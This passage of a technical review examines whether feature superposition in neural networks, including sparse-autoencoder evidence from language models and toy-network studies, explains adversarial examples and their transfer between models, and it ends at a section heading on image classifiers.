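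Something similar happens with quantities that can be positive or negative. SAE coefficients are usually zero or positive, so an SAE needs two features with opposite directions to cover both signs of one quantity. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied features that are active on a large share of tokens and found pairs with nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions. Such a pair may represent one feature of the model rather than two concepts that share a line.

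The design of the SAE can determine whether correlated features look perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, start with the simplest design, in which the encoder has no bias and uses the same directions of length 1 as the decoder. Suppose features i and j are active at strengths zᵢ and zⱼ, and their directions have a cosine of ρ. The encoder computes zᵢ + ρzⱼ for feature i, but accurate reconstruction requires zᵢ. These values are equal only if ρ is zero, so training pushes features that are active together towards perpendicular directions. Adding a bias of −ρ times the usual value of zⱼ makes them equal on average without changing the angle, and a separate encoder direction can make them exactly equal, also without changing the angle.

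Their experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, fit this analysis. The more constrained SAEs reduced overlap specifically among features that were active together, while the freer ones allowed constructive contributions. So the same activations can appear to support either view, depending on the SAE.

Costa and Tolooshams also propose a measure of "effective interference", which multiplies the cosine of the angle between two features by how often both are active and by the average product of their strengths when they are. It helps find the overlaps that matter on ordinary text, but it cannot test whether angles follow co-occurrence, because co-occurrence is one of its factors.

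### Writing and reading along different directions

Garg and colleagues show how much a feature's probe vector can differ from its representation vector. They start with a set of nearly perpendicular unit vectors, made up of one vector cᵢ for each feature i and two extra vectors, a\* and b\*. Feature i's representation vector is cᵢ + λa\*, and its probe vector is cᵢ + λb\*.

Since a\* and b\* are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ, each probe has a dot product of about 1 with its own feature's representation vector and about 0 with any other's. With λ = 3, however, the cosine between a feature's representation and probe vectors is only 0.1, while the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of 0.9. A larger λ brings a feature's two vectors even closer to perpendicular. The large cosines come from the same kind of shared offset as in the table above, and here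 they don't prevent the probes from distinguishing the features.

This example needs long vectors, each about 3.2 units. Garg and colleagues proved that if no vector is longer than γ and no readout is wrong by more than ε, the cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ² = 10 and a small error, this lower bound is about 0.1, so the cosine in the example is as small as vectors of this length allow.

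An SAE's decoder directions correspond to representation vectors and its encoder directions to probe vectors, so the angle between them gives a rough idea of the angle between representation and probe vectors in real models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder directions. It averaged around 0.8 in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, with a dip in the early layers, and was substantially lower in the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

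A cosine of 0.8 between a feature's probe and its representation vector leaves an angle of about 37 degrees between them, which can be enough to prevent interference between strongly overlapping features. For example, suppose two features have representation vectors at 0 and 53 degrees in a plane, which gives a cosine of 0.6. If the first feature's probe is at −37 degrees and the second's is at 90 degrees, each probe has a cosine of 0.8 with its own feature's vector but is perpendicular to the other's, so the features don't interfere. An SAE's encoder is also only a stand-in for the language model's later layers, which have their own weights. A study of interference would have to compare those weights with the representation vectors, and none of the cosine measurements described so far does this.

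### The choice of inner product

Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors. For example, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8. If the data vary three times as widely along the first coordinate as along the second, a researcher may divide the first coordinate by 3 to put both coordinates on the same scale. The directions then become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

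This rescaling is called whitening, and the corrected dot product of Park, Choe and Veitch amounts to a version of it. They measure how the output directions of all the tokens in the vocabulary vary, then rescale the space so that the variation is equal in every direction. They aim to make independent concepts perpendicular, but *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* warns that this may distort concepts whose overlap is meaningful.

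To test the corrected product, Acharya and colleagues tried to carry concept directions from one language to another by aligning the two activation spaces, with and without whitening. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening improved the result in 50.3 percent of cases. A fake correction, which stretched the space by the same amounts but along random directions, improved it in 51.0 percent. On this task, the directions that Park, Choe and Veitch's theory picks out made no detectable difference. This removes one possible reason to prefer the corrected product, but it doesn't show which inner product gives the right angle between two concepts in one language.

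Acharya and colleagues also found that concept directions taken from activations lie mostly along dimensions where the output directions of tokens vary little, while differences between output directions lie mostly along dimensions where they vary a lot. Whitening stretches the low-variance dimensions and shrinks the high-variance ones. The angle between two words' output directions is therefore a poor guide to the angle between the same concepts in the activations.

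### Hierarchies, polytopes and random words

The best-known geometric result about related concepts depends on this corrected product. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch studied pairs of concepts in which one contains the other, such as "animal" and "mammal". They proved, under their definitions, that the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and found this pattern in the output directions of Gemma 2B. They also found that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope, a shape like a triangle or tetrahedron that can have more dimensions.

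The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges both findings by rerunning the original code on categories that should not have such a structure. In a set of emotions, the words for joy were roughly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Nonsense categories, such as one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", also showed the perpendicular pattern and formed polytopes. In a third test, the patterns appeared even when random numbers replaced the model's trained output directions. A shorter version of the post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, contains only the first two tests.

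Suppose whitening has made all word vectors perpendicular, with length 1, and a category is represented by the average of its members. For a category of "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", the average is m = (t + p + j)/3. The dot product of m with itself is 1/3, and so is its dot product with t. The step from the category to "toaster", t − m, therefore has a dot product of 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 with m, so the two are perpendicular. Likewise, the step from any group of words to a smaller group inside it is perpendicular to the larger group's average, whatever the words mean.

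A real model has more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can make the token vectors only approximately perpendicular, but the approximation is good in a space with thousands of dimensions. A few categories will also almost always form a polytope, because in so many dimensions the vector for one category almost never lies inside the shape formed by the others by chance. A commenter on the longer post added that the original study used the mammal words to calculate both the "mammal" and "animal" directions, so a plot with those directions as axes would put mammals in the expected corner anyway.

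Arbitrary categories pass the same test, so the pattern is no evidence that the model learned the hierarchies. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, though, and a model may well represent hierarchies in this way. Even if the pattern were real, it wouldn't contradict the first link, because only the step from the general concept to the specific one is perpendicular to the general concept. The two concepts themselves overlap, with a cosine of 0.58 between "toaster" and its category in the example.

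### Separating co-occurrence from shared meaning

Concepts with related meanings tend to occur together, so a positive relation between cosine and either one is hard to interpret. The informative pairs are those for which the two come apart:

| | Often in the same passages | Seldom in the same passages |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | "doctor" and "physician" | "colour" and "color" |
| Different meaning | "beach" and "July" | "beach" and "algebra" |

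If meaning determines the angle, "colour" and "color" should have a much larger cosine than "beach" and "July". If direct co-occurrence determines it, the order should be reversed. A fair comparison would match the pairs for frequency, count co-occurrence both on single tokens and within passages, and check that the result holds for several SAEs. The 32 axes of Kozlowski and Boutyline would be a convenient start because they form 496 pairs with human ratings that don't depend on any corpus. The only addition needed would be counts of how often the words for each pair of axes occur together.

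Even this comparison would leave it unclear whether a large cosine comes from similar meaning or from occurring with the same words. "Colour" and "color", for example, seldom appear in the same text, but both occur with "paint", "red" and "bright". The two explanations are hard to separate because words with similar meanings usually occur with similar words.

Experiments that change the text can at least separate the effect of two words appearing with the same other words from the effect of their appearing with each other. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months, and the word embeddings of the months still formed the circle. They also cite a 2020 study by Chiang and colleagues in which analogies such as king, queen, man and woman still held after every sentence that contained a pair of the words involved was removed.

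Their explanation depends on the number of dimensions in the embedding. If there are as many dimensions as words, the dot product of two words' vectors equals the statistic for that pair, so deleting their co-occurrences changes it directly. An embedding with fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns in the whole table of statistics. The seasonal pattern grows stronger with the number of seasonal words, and the twelve months account for only 144 entries in the table, so deleting those entries barely affects the pattern. Language models also have far fewer dimensions than tokens in their vocabulary. If the same reasoning applies to them, the angle between two concepts should depend less on how often they occur together than on how many other associations they share.

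Karkada and colleagues found that the dot products between a language model's representations of the months closely match the curve their theory derives from co-occurrence. But the months' meaning could also explain this pattern, just as it could explain the circle the months form.

A decisive test would be to train language models from scratch on two versions of a corpus. Two invented words would appear in the same passages in one version and in separate passages in the other, with the same neighbouring words in both. A larger cosine between the two words in the first version could then come only from direct co-occurrence. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on a language model, or to have compared cosines with co-occurrence while holding judged similarity fixed.

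## Do concepts that never occur together share directions?

The second link of the hypothesis is that concepts may share directions if they never occur together in the training data, because their overlap does no harm there. In toy networks, such features do share a line, but they point in opposite directions along it. If they pointed the same way, every input containing one would make the other look present. The evidence from language models mostly concerns concepts that exclude each other by meaning, whereas the hypothesis about attacks depends on concepts that could occur together but happen not to.

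### Opposite directions in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested anticorrelated sets of features, in which at most one feature in each set is active at a time. They trained several networks with a two-dimensional layer on two sets of two features. Training placed the two members of each set in opposite directions, so each set can have its own axis. When one member is active, the other's readout is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the network reconstructs all four features without error.

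The table gives each arrangement's average squared error over inputs with one of the two features active. The calculation uses the same assumptions as the earlier one for pairs that are always active together.

| Angle | Cosine | Squared error if never active together |
|---|---|---|
| 180 degrees | −1 | 0 |
| 120 degrees | −0.5 | 0 |
| 90 degrees | 0 | 0 |
| 60 degrees | 0.5 | 0.067 |
| 0 degrees | 1 | 0.167 |

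For features that never occur together, any angle of 90 degrees or more adds no error. Opposite directions have an advantage only when dimensions are scarce, because they let the pair use one dimension instead of two. Giving both features the same direction produces the largest error in the table, 0.167, which is the same error the network would get by dropping one of the features.

Features that never occur together can also share dimensions without being rare. If two independent features point in opposite directions, the arrangement fails whenever both are active, so it works well only if that seldom happens. If the two are never active together, this failure cannot occur, however common each feature is. Ivanov and colleagues give an example in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining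 axis. If every input contains one hand sign and one side of a coin, all five features are common, yet a ReLU recovers them exactly. When "rock" and "heads" are active, for example, the readouts before the ReLU are 1 for both, −0.5 for "paper" and "scissors", and −1 for "tails".

### Why overlap still matters during training

Overlap between two features that never occur together can still matter in training because, as the readout formula showed, a positive overlap causes errors on inputs that contain only one of them. Suppose "January" is active on 1 percent of tokens, "July" is never active with it, and their directions have a cosine of 0.5. In a billion tokens, "January" then produces a false "July" readout of 0.5 ten million times, giving training ten million chances to reduce the error. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) therefore reserves the term "harmful interference"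 for positive dot products, noting that a more positive product makes a spurious activation more likely.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) names the two problems. Alternating interference arises when one of two features is present and the network has to detect that the other is absent. Simultaneous interference arises when both are present and the network has to detect both at their correct strengths. The table shows the readout of feature A for three cosines between A and B, with each feature either on or off.

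| Active | Correct value | Cosine 0.3 | Cosine −0.3 | Cosine −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

Alternating interference is easier to handle than simultaneous interference, because the network only has to separate high readouts from low ones. A ReLU does this for the two negative cosines, and a threshold of 0.3 does it for the positive one. Simultaneous interference requires the same output for two different readouts, such as 1 and 1.3, but a ReLU preserves the difference.

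More neurons could correct some of these errors. For a cosine of 0.3, the expression ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 1) gives 0.7 for readouts of both 1 and 1.3, and 0 for a readout of 0.3. But if A and B never occur together, training puts no pressure on the model to learn this correction. No correction is possible for an antipodal pair at equal strength, because the two vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when both features are off. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder, however complex, can distinguish two inputs that produce the same activation.

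The two kinds of interference also differ in how often they occur. Gurnee and colleagues note that as a feature becomes rarer, alternating interference and the benefit of representing the feature both fall in proportion to its frequency, while simultaneous interference falls with the square of the frequency. They conclude that whether features share dimensions depends mainly on the harm from simultaneous interference. For features that never occur together, this harm is zero, so training can produce an arrangement that works for each feature alone but fails when both appear.

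### Small overlaps that add up

A positive overlap is harmless only while the interference stays below the threshold. Suppose three features each have a cosine of 0.15 with a fourth, the target, and the network subtracts 0.2 from the target's readout before applying the ReLU.

| Active at strength 1 | Readout of the target | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three | 0.15 | 0 |
| Two of the three | 0.30 | 0.10 |
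| All three | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Only the target | 1 | 0.80 |

If the three features appear only one at a time in the training data, the target's output is always correct during training. But an input that combines all three produces a false output of 0.25, almost a third of what the target itself produces. Seven such features would produce 0.85, slightly more than the target does. If pairs were common in training, the threshold would tend to rise to about 0.3, and three features together would still produce 0.15.

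The three features need not overlap with one another, so checking only the angles between the concepts in an unusual input could miss this failure. Each feature's overlap with the target can also be much smaller. If each had a cosine of 0.016 with the target, the typical size for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, thirteen active features would be enough to cross a threshold of 0.2.

A network with many features can't avoid positive overlaps by placing features in opposite directions. A space of d dimensions can hold at most 2d directions with no positive cosine between any two, a limit reached by placing an opposite pair on each axis. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 8,192 directions, far fewer than the number of tokens in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary. A language model that represents many more features than dimensions must therefore use thresholds, or an equivalent mechanism, to suppress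 the interference from positive overlaps.

### Packing many exclusive features together

Thresholds work especially well when features never occur together. If only one of a group of on/off features can be active at a time, the network can arrange them all around a circle and set a threshold that only the active feature's readout exceeds. With twelve evenly spaced features, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87. A threshold of 0.87 leaves 0.13 for the active feature and nothing for the rest, and a larger weight can scale the 0.13 back up to 1. A hundred features also fit, but the threshold then leaves only 0.002 for the active feature, so even slight noise would cause errors.

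Features that exclude each other therefore need not point in opposite directions. For example, a date cannot fall in both January and February, yet the directions for these months are close together on a calendar circle. This arrangement works if the network only has to find the largest readout, but it fails for features that vary in strength, because "January" at half strength would have a readout of 0.5, below the threshold.

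Gurnee and colleagues use a similar construction to explain how language models recognise fixed phrases. A model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something different from its parts. The researchers took 21 such phrases and looked for neurons in Pythia models that respond to each phrase but not to either of its words in other contexts. They found many, but these neurons also respond to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

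No single neuron identifies "social security" reliably, but the sum of three neurons separates it almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. In a simplified model of how this could work, each phrase activates three neurons equally, and any two phrases share at most one neuron. Their directions then have a cosine of at most 1/3, so a threshold can remove the interference from any one other phrase. But if three other phrases were active at once, each sharing a different neuron with "social security", the readout for "social security" would be 1 even though the phrase is absent.

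Two different two-token phrases can't end at the same token, so Gurnee and colleagues expect phrase detection to be especially well suited to superposition. They also predicted that neurons used this way would combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, which act as thresholds. Across seven Pythia models, this combination was most pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers. The pattern fits their explanation, but it doesn't show which phrases share neurons or whether they do so because they can't end at the same token.

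Two concepts that never occur together at one token may still occur together in later layers. Attention, which moves information between tokens, adds together contributions from several earlier positions, so two phrases that never end at the same token can both affect the activation at a later one.

### Looking for opposite directions in language models

If language models stored unrelated concepts in antipodal pairs, an ordinary SAE would have trouble detecting them because its coefficients cannot be negative. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy network whose antipodal pairs have cosines of about −0.9998. One dictionary direction lined up almost exactly with one pair's axis, so a score based on the cosine's absolute value counted both features as recovered. But the corresponding SAE feature activated for only one of them.

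In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built an SAE whose coefficients can take either sign, so that one dictionary direction can represent two opposite features. They trained it on activations from the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Between 4 and 77 percent of the SAE's features were clearly active with both signs, depending on the model, the part of the layer and the dictionary size.

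In a blinded audit, judges could rarely name any opposition between the two sides, such as pressure that is too high versus too low. One feature in Pythia-1B had the phrase "Parent Revolution" on one side and media owned by Murdoch on the other. Such pairs look like what the second link predicts for unrelated concepts.

The SAE itself may instead have put unrelated concepts on the same line to save space in its dictionary. Wieciech and colleagues warn that this can inflate their figures and that other errors can lower them, so the percentages are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of antipodal pairs in the model. Their toy test shows how difficult the measurement is. They placed 16 pairs of mutually exclusive, opposite features in a plane, and when two or more pairs were active at once, the SAE found a single direction for less than 5 percent of the pairs. A plane is far more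 crowded than a language model's layer, but their comparisons on language models also had many SAE features active at once, about 64 per token.

### Whole subspaces for exclusive concepts

Concepts can also share a subspace without sharing a line. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from the idea that a model's features form groups, where at most one feature in a group is active at a time and features from different groups combine freely. For example, the possible grammatical subjects of a sentence could form one group and the possible previous tokens another. They argue that training should make features within a group overlap and keep the groups perpendicular, so that each group has its own subspace. They suggest that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than rarity.

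The first test used the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20. Each group had one active feature on 75 percent of inputs and none on the rest, so features in the same group never occurred together. After training, features from different groups were perpendicular, and only features in the same group overlapped. The network reconstructed all but 5.9 percent of the variance.

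Each group occupied five dimensions. At most ten directions can fit in five dimensions without any pair having a positive cosine, so some of the 20 features in a group must overlap positively. If the feature vectors have equal length, the typical cosine within a group has an absolute value of at least 0.4. The network therefore learned considerable positive overlap between features that never occurred together, as well as harmless negative overlap.

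To find such subspaces in a language model, where nobody knows the features, Huang and Hahn developed a method called neighbour distance minimisation. It uses only the model's activations and works as follows:

1. Rotate the activation space and divide its coordinates into blocks, each of which is a candidate subspace.
2. For every activation, look at the part that lies in one block and measure the distance to the most similar part among the other activations. Do the same for every block.
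3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances smaller on average.
4. Merge two blocks if knowing the activation in one still reveals a lot about the activation in the other, then continue training.

The second step relies on how activations project onto a block. If the block contains exactly one group, every activation projects onto one of a few lines, so the projections have close neighbours. If the block mixes parts of two groups, the projections fill the space between the lines and lie further apart. In the toy network, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly without access to the feature directions.

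Earlier research had identified where GPT-2 Small uses certain information, such as the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject. Huang and Hahn replaced the part of an activation in one subspace with the corresponding part from another input and measured how much the model's output changed. If one subspace carries the information, replacing it should have a large effect and replacing any other should have almost none. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it.

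Their method averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from groups of SAE features and 0.21 for random subspaces. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory, but some individual scores were as low as 0.38. When they examined one layer by hand, they found separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the general topic.

The tests on two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, used prompts that contradict what the model has learned. For example, a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature might be followed by a question about the field of his prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". In Qwen, one 256-dimensional subspace affected only the recalled answer, and another 64-dimensional subspace affected only the copied one. Gemma also had subspaces that affected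 one kind of answer and hardly affected the other.

These experiments are good evidence that different values of one variable tend to occupy the same subspace. They are much weaker evidence about whether the values' directions overlap, because a subspace of 64 dimensions has room for 64 perpendicular features, and Huang and Hahn did not measure the angles inside the subspaces they found in language models. The subspaces are perpendicular to each other only because the method requires it. The results also do not confirm that exclusion explains the grouping. Huang and Hahn offer a second justification for the method, that it makes subspaces as statistically independent as possible, and this would hold even if the features did not form exclusive groups.

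### Logical exclusion and accidental absence

Concepts may never occur together for two reasons, which have different consequences for the hypothesis. Some concepts logically exclude each other because they are values of the same attribute, such as two different previous tokens. Others could occur together but happen not to in the training data.

In the Pythia phrases and most of the GPT-2 Small subspaces, the concepts logically exclude each other. The toy experiments can't distinguish logical exclusion from accident, because the features never occur together in either case. The signed SAEs may have found accidental cases, but the SAEs, rather than the model, may have put the concepts on one line. The topic subspace in GPT-2 Small comes closest to what the hypothesis requires, since a text can combine two topics that usually appear apart. However, topics can share a subspace without their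 directions overlapping.

An attacker can do little with concepts that logically exclude each other. For example, no prompt can put two different tokens immediately before the same word. But concepts that exclude each other in the world don't always do so in the model. A sentence may have both Alice and Bob as its subject, and an ambiguous passage may partly activate two readings even though only one can be correct. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may represent subtle properties as something like probabilities, in which case two incompatible properties could both be partly active.

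If two rare concepts never occur together in the training data just by chance, that should have almost no effect by itself on the geometry. When two independent features are each active on one token in a million, inputs with exactly one of them are about two million times as common as inputs with both. Removing the few joint inputs barely changes the loss, so training should treat this pair like any other pair of rare concepts. The hypothesis therefore requires only the ordinary overlap among rare features, which training has corrected for the combinations in its data but not for others. It doesn't require a special mechanism that assigns shared directions to concepts that never occur together. But the overlap may be very small for any one pair, in which case a failure would require several concepts at once.

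A model can gain more by sharing neurons between common topics that usually appear separately. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each of which represents a feature of Python code in programs and a feature of romance novels in fiction. Other features in the activation indicate which kind of text is present. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 for either a loop in a program or a love letter in a novel. A later layer could compute ReLU(neuron + Python context − 1) to detect the loop and ReLU(neuron + romance context − 1) to detect the letter, where each context feature is 0 or 1. For a loop in an ordinary program, the results are 1 and 0, so sharing the neuron does no harm. In a love story about a programmer that includes some code, both context features are 1, so the layer detects a love letter whenever there is a loop.

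## Can unseen combinations of concepts fool a network?

The third link of the hypothesis is that a network makes errors on inputs that combine concepts in ways its training data never did. Researchers can test this in small networks whose feature directions they know, but most have instead tested networks on adversarial examples. These are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong, even though the correct answer is the same. Such an alteration changes many features by small amounts, and a person may not notice it. Of the four main studies, only the last built inputs from a few recognisable concepts.

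### Average and worst-case interference

Training reduces the average loss on the training data, so a rare combination of concepts has little influence on the trained network, and one that never appears has none. If a combination appears once in a billion inputs, a loss on it a million times the usual size raises the average by only 0.1 percent.

We can calculate the gap between typical and worst-case interference for the toy network of the first view. Suppose an attacker adds a list of small changes, δ, to the input. If we ignore the threshold and the ReLU, the readout of feature i changes by the dot product of δ with row i of WᵀW. This row contains the dot products between feature i's direction and every feature's direction. Without superposition, it has a 1 for feature i and zeros elsewhere, so an attacker can only change the readout by changing feature i itself. With superposition, Elhage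 and colleagues write the row as (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each ε lets the attacker change the readout through another feature.

If δ has length at most r, the most effective δ is parallel to the row and changes the readout by r times the row's length. For n directions of length 1 spread evenly over d dimensions, the row's length is √(n/d). With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is about 2.2, so the attack is 2.2 times as effective as it would be without superposition. A random δ of length r typically changes the readout by only 0.22r, a tenth as much, so tests with random noise could miss most of the weakness.

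Thresholds don't remove this weakness, because the network learns them from the sums its training data produce. An attacker can combine contributions that are harmless individually but together cross a threshold, as the three features did in the earlier example.

Mathematical guarantees also differ in whether they cover typical or worst-case inputs. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) divides the permitted readout error between interference and noise, then bounds the probability that either exceeds its share. A small probability of failure is reassuring for ordinary inputs but not for inputs chosen because they fail. As described earlier, linear readouts that must work for every combination need the number of dimensions to grow roughly with the square of the number of active features. Shi and colleagues note that roughly linear growth is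 enough for methods that search for a sparse set of features to explain the activation, but a projection followed by a threshold does not perform such a search.

### More features per dimension, more vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues tested this weakness by attacking their toy networks with input changes of up to 10 percent of the average input's length. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss. On very sparse data, the ReLUs output zero about 99 percent of the time, so the slope was often zero. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the rows of WᵀW and used the most damaging one.

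Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The calculation above may explain this, because if the change in a readout grows with √(n/d), the squared error grows with n/d, the number of features per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues point out that more data of the same kind would not remove the weakness, because even with unlimited sparse data, the best solution uses superposition and remains open to attack. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that do not involve it.

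### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this experiment and also tested the reverse effect. They trained networks with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions on data that ranged from all features being active to only a tenth of them. To avoid the problem of flat slopes, they added a little noise to each input before taking one gradient step. Sparser data led to more superposition and more vulnerability. When they calculated attacks as Elhage and colleagues had, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

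Sparsity changes the inputs as well as the network, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made toy networks easier to attack. They argue that the change in inputs should work against this result, because fewer active features open fewer ReLUs, which lets less of an attack through. They also trained a second set of networks at the same sparsity levels on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. This made the networks less vulnerable and reduced superposition, with fewer features stored per dimension. In the pair of networks the researchers examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features on average.

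Vulnerability dipped when the networks switched to antipodal pairs, even though they were storing about two features per dimension, so it did not depend only on the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but one likely reason is that raising a feature in an antipodal pair can only lower its partner's readout, so several raised features can't add up to a false one. This matters for the hypothesis because toy networks tend to use antipodal pairs for features that never occur together. The arrangement still fails if both features in a pair are active, but it seems harder to fool with small changes than an arrangement with many positive overlaps.

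The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is indirect. Gorton and Lewis could not change its superposition, so they compared versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active features, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But a network that discards fine detail might also have activations that vary along fewer directions. Those activations would be easier to reconstruct even if all the network's features were perpendicular.

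They also counted how many SAE features each image activated. In the last layer they examined, a strong multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack left it almost unchanged at 128. Interference could cause such an increase, but so could a poor fit, since an SAE may need many features to describe activations unlike those it was trained on.

### Calculating an attack from the angles

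If interference causes these errors, the angles between directions should predict which changes to an input will fool a network. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a task where each input contains several numbers as evidence for each class, and the class with the largest total is correct. They could therefore recalculate the correct answer after every attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

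The network compresses the input x into an activation h = Wₑx and gives class c the score w_c · h. To make class t overtake class s, an attacker has to increase the difference between their scores. A change δ increases it by (w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ. For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

These networks write and read each class along nearly the same direction. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for any class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s), which includes unrelated classes whose directions overlap with w_t − w_s.

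To see how this can fool a network, suppose class 1 points at 0 degrees, class 2 at 90 degrees and class 3 at −45 degrees, all with length 1. The directions come from a small example in the paper's appendix, but the evidence values are made up.

| Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3 | Scores | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0 | 0.40, 0.50, −0.07 | Class 2 | Class 2 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.03 | Class 1 | Class 2 |

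A little evidence for class 3 is enough to make class 1 overtake class 2. The formula changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the ratio 1 to −1 to 1.41, so adding evidence for the irrelevant third class is more effective than changing the evidence for class 1 or class 2. If class 3 pointed at 45 degrees, midway between classes 1 and 2, it would raise both of their scores equally, and the formula would leave its evidence unchanged. Both layouts use the same two-dimensional space, so counting dimensions would not show which attack works.

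Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with successful attacks found by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps up the slope of the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was about zero for random changes.

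We should expect this agreement in a linear network, because the gradient of the difference between two scores points exactly in the formula's direction everywhere, and a search that follows the gradient should find it. But the agreement was just as close with a ReLU added. Two methods that don't use the network's gradients also found attacks that partly matched the formula, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.55 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

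Removing the compression is a stronger test of whether overlap causes the errors. When the network had one dimension per class, its class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Any change to the input that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

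They also varied the number of classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs that the network still classified correctly.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

No attack succeeded without compression, at one class per dimension. The figures there are still below 100 percent, presumably because they also count inputs that the network got wrong before the attack. Further to the right, the number of classes rises along with the compression, and having more classes makes the task harder. But the number of classes can't explain the whole decline, because at four classes per dimension the wider network is more robust than the narrower one, even though it has to distinguish 20 classes rather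 than 8.

These results show that overlap alone can create adversarial examples, but they are less direct evidence about unseen combinations. When features switch on independently, as in the uncorrelated version of the task, every combination can occur in training, though some are very rare. The attacks are unusual mainly because they change many inputs slightly in a coordinated pattern.

### When attacks transfer

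The fourth link of the hypothesis is that an input that fools one model may also fool others trained on similar data. The formula for the best attack depends on the dot products between directions. Rotating all the directions in a network together preserves these dot products, so the best attack stays the same. Two networks can therefore be vulnerable to the same inputs even if their activations look quite different, but the overlaps between the same concepts need to match.

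Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and tested whether attacks made for one network worked on another. Correlations in the data determined how similarly the networks arranged concepts.

| Correlations in the training data | Average share of attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | 33% |
| Across all classes | 98% |

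In the last case, the classes formed a ring and neighbours often occurred together, which nearly fixed the layout. Without correlations, each network learned its own layout, and changes that pushed one network towards the wrong answer could push another away from it. So shared data can make attacks transfer between networks that start from different weights, if the data constrain the angles tightly enough.

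Real data may not constrain these arrangements so well. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers developed similar overlaps from one run to the next, with the directions for cats and dogs close together, for example. When the researchers instead started from a model already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100 percent, the class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random between runs. They suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch resembled each other because they had trouble distinguishing the same pairs of classes. If so, more accurate models could share less of the geometry that makes attacks transfer, at least in the final layer.

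### Image classifiers and weight decay

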